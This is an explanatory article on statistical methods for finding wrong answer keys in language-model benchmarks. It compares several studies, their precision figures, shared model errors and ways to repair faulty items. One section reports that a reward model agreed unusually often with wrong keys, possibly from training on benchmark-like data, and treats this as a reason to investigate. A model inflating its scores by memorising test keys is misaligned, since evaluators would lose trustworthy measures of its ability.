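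### Two ceilings for 19,164 items

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer apply this comparison to answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are ordinary multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, are *preference benchmarks*. Each item shows a prompt with two or more responses, and the key is the response recorded as the best.

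Land and Bikel first left out 137 items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every model that writes text gave the same answer. They then estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success rose with accuracy on the rest of the test. Keeping these abilities fixed, they fitted a curve to each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with the ceiling d forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. The indicator is the difference between the two fits:

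Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the fitted curve gives to each model's actual result. If Δℓ is positive, a curve that falls to zero fits the results better than one that rises to 100%. In the four-model example, using the curves from the table, Δℓ is about 0.35, so the miskeyed curve fits better than the hard one.

Fitting the ceiling d freely and flagging items with a low value would be simpler, but many items would be hard to rank. The fitted ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, with little difference within either group. The fitting procedure can also converge on a poor solution. For one item with a wrong key, it returned a ceiling of 0.73 although a falling curve fitted better.

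Δℓ was positive for 874 items, about 5%. The table compares the *precision* of several methods, meaning the share of each method's 200 most suspicious items that had a wrong key.

| Method | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Δℓ | 95.0% |
| How often the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% |
| Low fitted ceiling d | 87.0% |
| How often all models reject the key | 73.5% |

Counting only the ten strongest models gives most of the improvement and requires only a spreadsheet. The two forced fits add another 3.5 points.

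### How far to trust the 95%

Most of the verdicts behind these percentages come from a language model, GPT-5.4, because Land and Bikel could not have people check 20,000 items. GPT-5.4 read up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, then classified the key as wrong, correct or a matter of taste. The 95% excludes items classified as a matter of taste. When the researchers counted those as faults too, 81% of all 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

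GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of the items, but it may still make the same mistakes as the other strong models. As a further check, Land and Bikel read every item outside GPQA with a Δℓ above 0.05, more than 500 items. They found that GPT-5.4 correctly identified many faults but sometimes favored the keyed answer when neither answer was clearly better.

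Land and Bikel counted every GPQA Diamond key as correct. This can change the 95% by at most half a percentage point, since only one GPQA question is in the top 200. But it means the study doesn't measure precision for questions that difficult.

RM-Bench, which contains several versions of the same items, accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items, while the three ordinary multiple-choice tests together account for only 32. The high precision is therefore mainly evidence about preference benchmarks, where a non-specialist can often see that the recorded response is worse.

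### Where the faults came from

The most common cause was a mechanical rule for choosing the key. RM-Bench has a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each response, and its hardest setting pairs the short version of the better response with the formatted version of the worse one. The short version is sometimes useless. For a request to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the response recorded as better only restates the task in one sentence, while the other contains working code. The method flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat subset.

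Other keys were already wrong in an older benchmark. One MMLU-Pro question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The curve is 209.1 metres long (option F), but the key is 198.7 metres (option B). The original textbook problem had the correct answer, and the error appeared when MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option question. JudgeBench then used the faulty key to decide which of two responses was better. One gave 198.7 metres and the other 202.7, so both were wrong.

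The remaining items have no single best answer. In the multiple-choice version of MATH, all 16 items with a Δℓ above 0.05 list the same answer twice in different notation. One asks for a point in polar coordinates, and options A and C are both (4, π), but the code for one has an extra space. If strong models consistently pick A and the key is C, the item looks miskeyed.

The item-by-item fits can't detect a wrong key when no model chooses the keyed answer, because success on the item then doesn't vary with ability. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 items of this kind among those they had left out, and judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five a matter of taste. Evaluators should therefore list such items separately before running a statistical method.

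### A model that agreed with the wrong keys

The same results can also reveal an unusual model. Six of the 114 models were *reward models*, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training other models. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This rate is an unusually high q in the formula for accuracy with wrong keys, so the errors raise the model's benchmark scores relative to the others.

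Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, which may include benchmark items or similar ones. The developers may also have chosen training data or model versions that did well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not examine the training data, and they treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model had seen the keys. A model might also agree with a wrong key because it has learned the crude rule that produced the key. On the ordinary multiple-choice tests, the reward models did not agree with wrong keys unusually often.

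### Flagging items by their correlations

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the simpler *Rasch model*, P = σ(θ − b). It has no guessing or separate ceiling, and every item has the same discrimination. They show that if a language model's total score contains all the information about its ability, the Rasch model must hold, and success on any two items can't be negatively correlated.

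Suppose 100 models answer two sound items: 50 get both right, 30 get both wrong, 10 get only the first right and 10 get only the second right. The product for matching results, 50 · 30, is larger than the product for opposite results, 10 · 10, so the correlation between the items is positive. If the second item is miskeyed, 5 models might get both right and 15 both wrong, while 55 get only the first right and 25 only the second. Then 5 · 15 is far smaller than 55 · 25, so the correlation is negative.

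Truong and colleagues averaged each question's *tetrachoric correlations* with all the others. This type of correlation assumes that each right or wrong answer reflects a hidden, continuous level of performance. Using results from 40 to 91 models, they had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai exams. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions were faulty.

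Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, replace the correlation with a measure that assumes less about the shape of the relationship. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function that best predicts the results on one item from those on the other. They calculate the share of variation it explains, attach a minus sign if higher scores on one item tend to go with lower scores on the other, and average over all pairs. For items marked only right or wrong, the measure is close to a squared correlation that keeps its original sign, but it also works for partial credit.

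They measure success by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. The AUC is 0.5 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | High-school mathematics (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
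| Discrimination a from item response theory | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than tetrachoric correlation on one of the three tests and about equal to it on the others. It is also faster. On GSM8K, Hardy and colleagues calculated it and many other statistics in 22 seconds, while tetrachoric correlation alone took more than three minutes. They relied on earlier reviews, including one by Truong and colleagues, to identify the faulty items. For the five MMLU subjects, Truong and colleagues reviewed only 50 items, chosen by tetrachoric correlation. Faulty items that nobody had reviewed probably count as sound, which favours tetrachoric correlation.

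The three studies differ in so many ways that their headline figures don't show which method is best.

| | Land and Bikel | Truong and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a fault | Success falls as ability rises | Low or negative correlation with other items | Other items explain little, or point the other way |
| Who decided what was faulty | Mostly GPT-5.4, plus the researchers | Human reviewers | Reviewers in earlier studies |
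| Result | 95% precision in the top 200 | Up to 84% precision in the top 50 | AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 |

The choice of statistic may matter less than it appears from the table. Land and Bikel also ranked the same items by how weakly success on each one correlated with accuracy on the others. This simple method had 98% precision in the top 100, the same as Δℓ, and 88% in the top 200.

The number of models matters more. Land and Bikel's precision in the top 100 questions stayed at 97% with half the models but dropped to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, updated regularly as new models appear.

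### Suspicious items with nothing wrong in them

A negative correlation can also come from the software that reads the answers. The question and key are both correct for a GSM8K problem about what Peter paid for 20 popsicles and four ice cream bars, but the harness accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation lost the point.

Grading problems can outnumber real faults. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K items, showing it each question, the recorded answer and several models' responses. Human reviewers found about 30 of the items invalid, and 93% of those were grading problems. When o1 called an item invalid, it was right 98% of the time. GSM8K has open answers, but a multiple-choice extraction rule that misreads the strongest models' wording would have the same effect. Evaluators should therefore read some responses to a suspicious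 item before they change its key.

### New options, new ambiguities

People who build harder tests can look for faults before publication. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make existing questions harder through *answer pooling*. They combine the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. For five four-option questions, this lowers the chance of guessing all the answers from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million.

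On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.5% in the usual format and 92.3% with pooled options, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Eltahir and colleagues attribute the drops to *elimination credit*, the points a model gains in the usual format by ruling out the few distractors written for a question. As a control, they replaced all the distractors in the pool with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then scored at least as well as in the usual format, so the longer list alone doesn't explain the drops.

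Pooling the options of several questions can create faulty items, because an option written for one question may also answer another. To check for this, three models received each question with its passage, the pool and the key, and named any other option they judged correct. At least two models named one for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). The option they named was another question's key in 36 cases and a distractor in 77. Only 72% of the groups contained no such question. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered every question correctly in 56.2% of these groups, compared with 52.0% of all groups.

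All three checking models come from Google, and one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is also one of the tested models. Some of the 113 questions may therefore be sound questions that related models get wrong in the same way. The instructions also present the key as correct, so this check is better at finding a second correct option than at finding a wrong key.

### When strong models share a mistake

All these methods rely on strong models being right when they agree. If the models share a misconception, an item with a correct key can look miskeyed.

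Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU questions. When two models both chose an option other than the keyed answer, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match only a third of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Some of these shared errors must be correct answers to miskeyed questions, but wrong keys are too rare in MMLU to explain most of them.

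More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Counting only the strongest models greatly improved precision, but it also selects the models whose mistakes are most alike, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent experts would.

Using models from many companies helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges have about equally correlated errors whether or not they come from the same provider. Models sold by different companies may even be near-duplicates. In Kim and colleagues' data, Palmyra X v3 and text-unicorn, a version of Google's PaLM 2, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. These appear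 to be the two models whose scores were identical in every MMLU-Redux comparison. Land and Bikel excluded such pairs by requiring the correlation between any two models' results to be below 0.8.

The objection applies more often in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different companies agreed on an answer other than the recorded one for six of 198 GPQA questions, but for none of 530 competition mathematics problems. In two of the six cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer because of its wording. The paper treats the other four as shared errors. In one of these, all four models answered that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the recorded answer is 3,536.

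Another of the four is less clear. The models gave a molecule's enthalpy of formation, a measure of energy, as 1,900 kJ per mole, and the recorded answer is 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. The models' answer is not a misconception unless the question asks for a value per gram. Their majority answer matched the recorded one on only 37% of the GPQA questions, which is low for such models, so the grader may have rejected many other correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four of its models missed six of 46 GPQA questions, and lists shared misconceptions and faulty items as possible causes.

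Even a low rate of shared mistakes matters when wrong keys are rare. Suppose strong models agree on the same wrong option for 2% of correctly keyed items, roughly the rate in *LLMs as a Jury* without the two grading faults, and reject the key on 80% of miskeyed ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the precision of their disagreement would be:

| Share of miskeyed items | Miskeyed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
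|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 3% | 24 | 19 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 20 | 17% |

The same method can therefore work well on a carelessly built benchmark and poorly on one that experts have checked, such as GPQA Diamond. On the six questions that Land and Bikel flagged there, weaker models appear to guess while stronger ones converge on a plausible option. A falling curve fits this pattern whether or not that option is correct, and adding more models of the same kind would not show whether it is.

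Only evidence from outside the models' votes can show whether the key is wrong. Anyone can verify the 209.1 metres in the hawk question by calculation, and a chemist can work out which product forms in one of the six GPQA questions. Another of the six asks which problems are the "most common" sources of hidden errors in genomics. The keyed answer lists two, while the strong models tend to choose an answer that lists three. Without survey data, even specialists may disagree on the answer.

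### Delete, re-key or accept several answers

Once someone has confirmed a fault, the right repair depends on what is wrong.

| Repair | When it fits | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the key | Exactly one option is correct, but it isn't the key | Set the hawk question's key to 209.1 metres | A mistaken reviewer creates a new wrong key |
| Accept several options | More than one option is correct | Accept both copies of (4, π) | With two of four options accepted, a guess succeeds half the time |
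| Delete the item | No option is correct, or necessary information is missing | Two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, but 240 is not an option | The test gets shorter and may cover some subjects less well |

Changing the key preserves the most information, because the question can again separate models that answer correctly from those that don't, but it also requires the most certainty. Accepting several options suits questions with two reasonable readings. In a GSM8K problem about a carriage ride, the first paid hour costs $15 and each later hour is "twice the cost". The total for three paid hours is $75 if each later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price doubles every hour. The key is $75, but most of the models chose $105. Accepting both answers avoids penalising either reading, though rewording the question would be cleaner.

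Evaluators can apply all three repairs to saved responses in minutes. If they reword a question or add a missing option, they have to run every model again.

Copies of the same item may need different repairs. The hawk question in MMLU-Pro can be corrected because the right value is among the options. The JudgeBench version has to be deleted or have its responses replaced, since neither response is right.

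Hardy and colleagues suggest reviewing the most suspicious items, fixing or removing the faulty ones, recalculating the scores and repeating the process. The review is essential. Suppose a model matches 190 of 198 keys, and six of its eight misses are items on which all strong models choose the same option instead of the keyed one. Its score rises from 96.0% to 99.0% if the evaluator deletes the six items, changes their keys to the models' answers, or accepts either answer. If the original keys were correct, the three-point gain is false, and the benchmark has lost six questions that were still hard for strong models.
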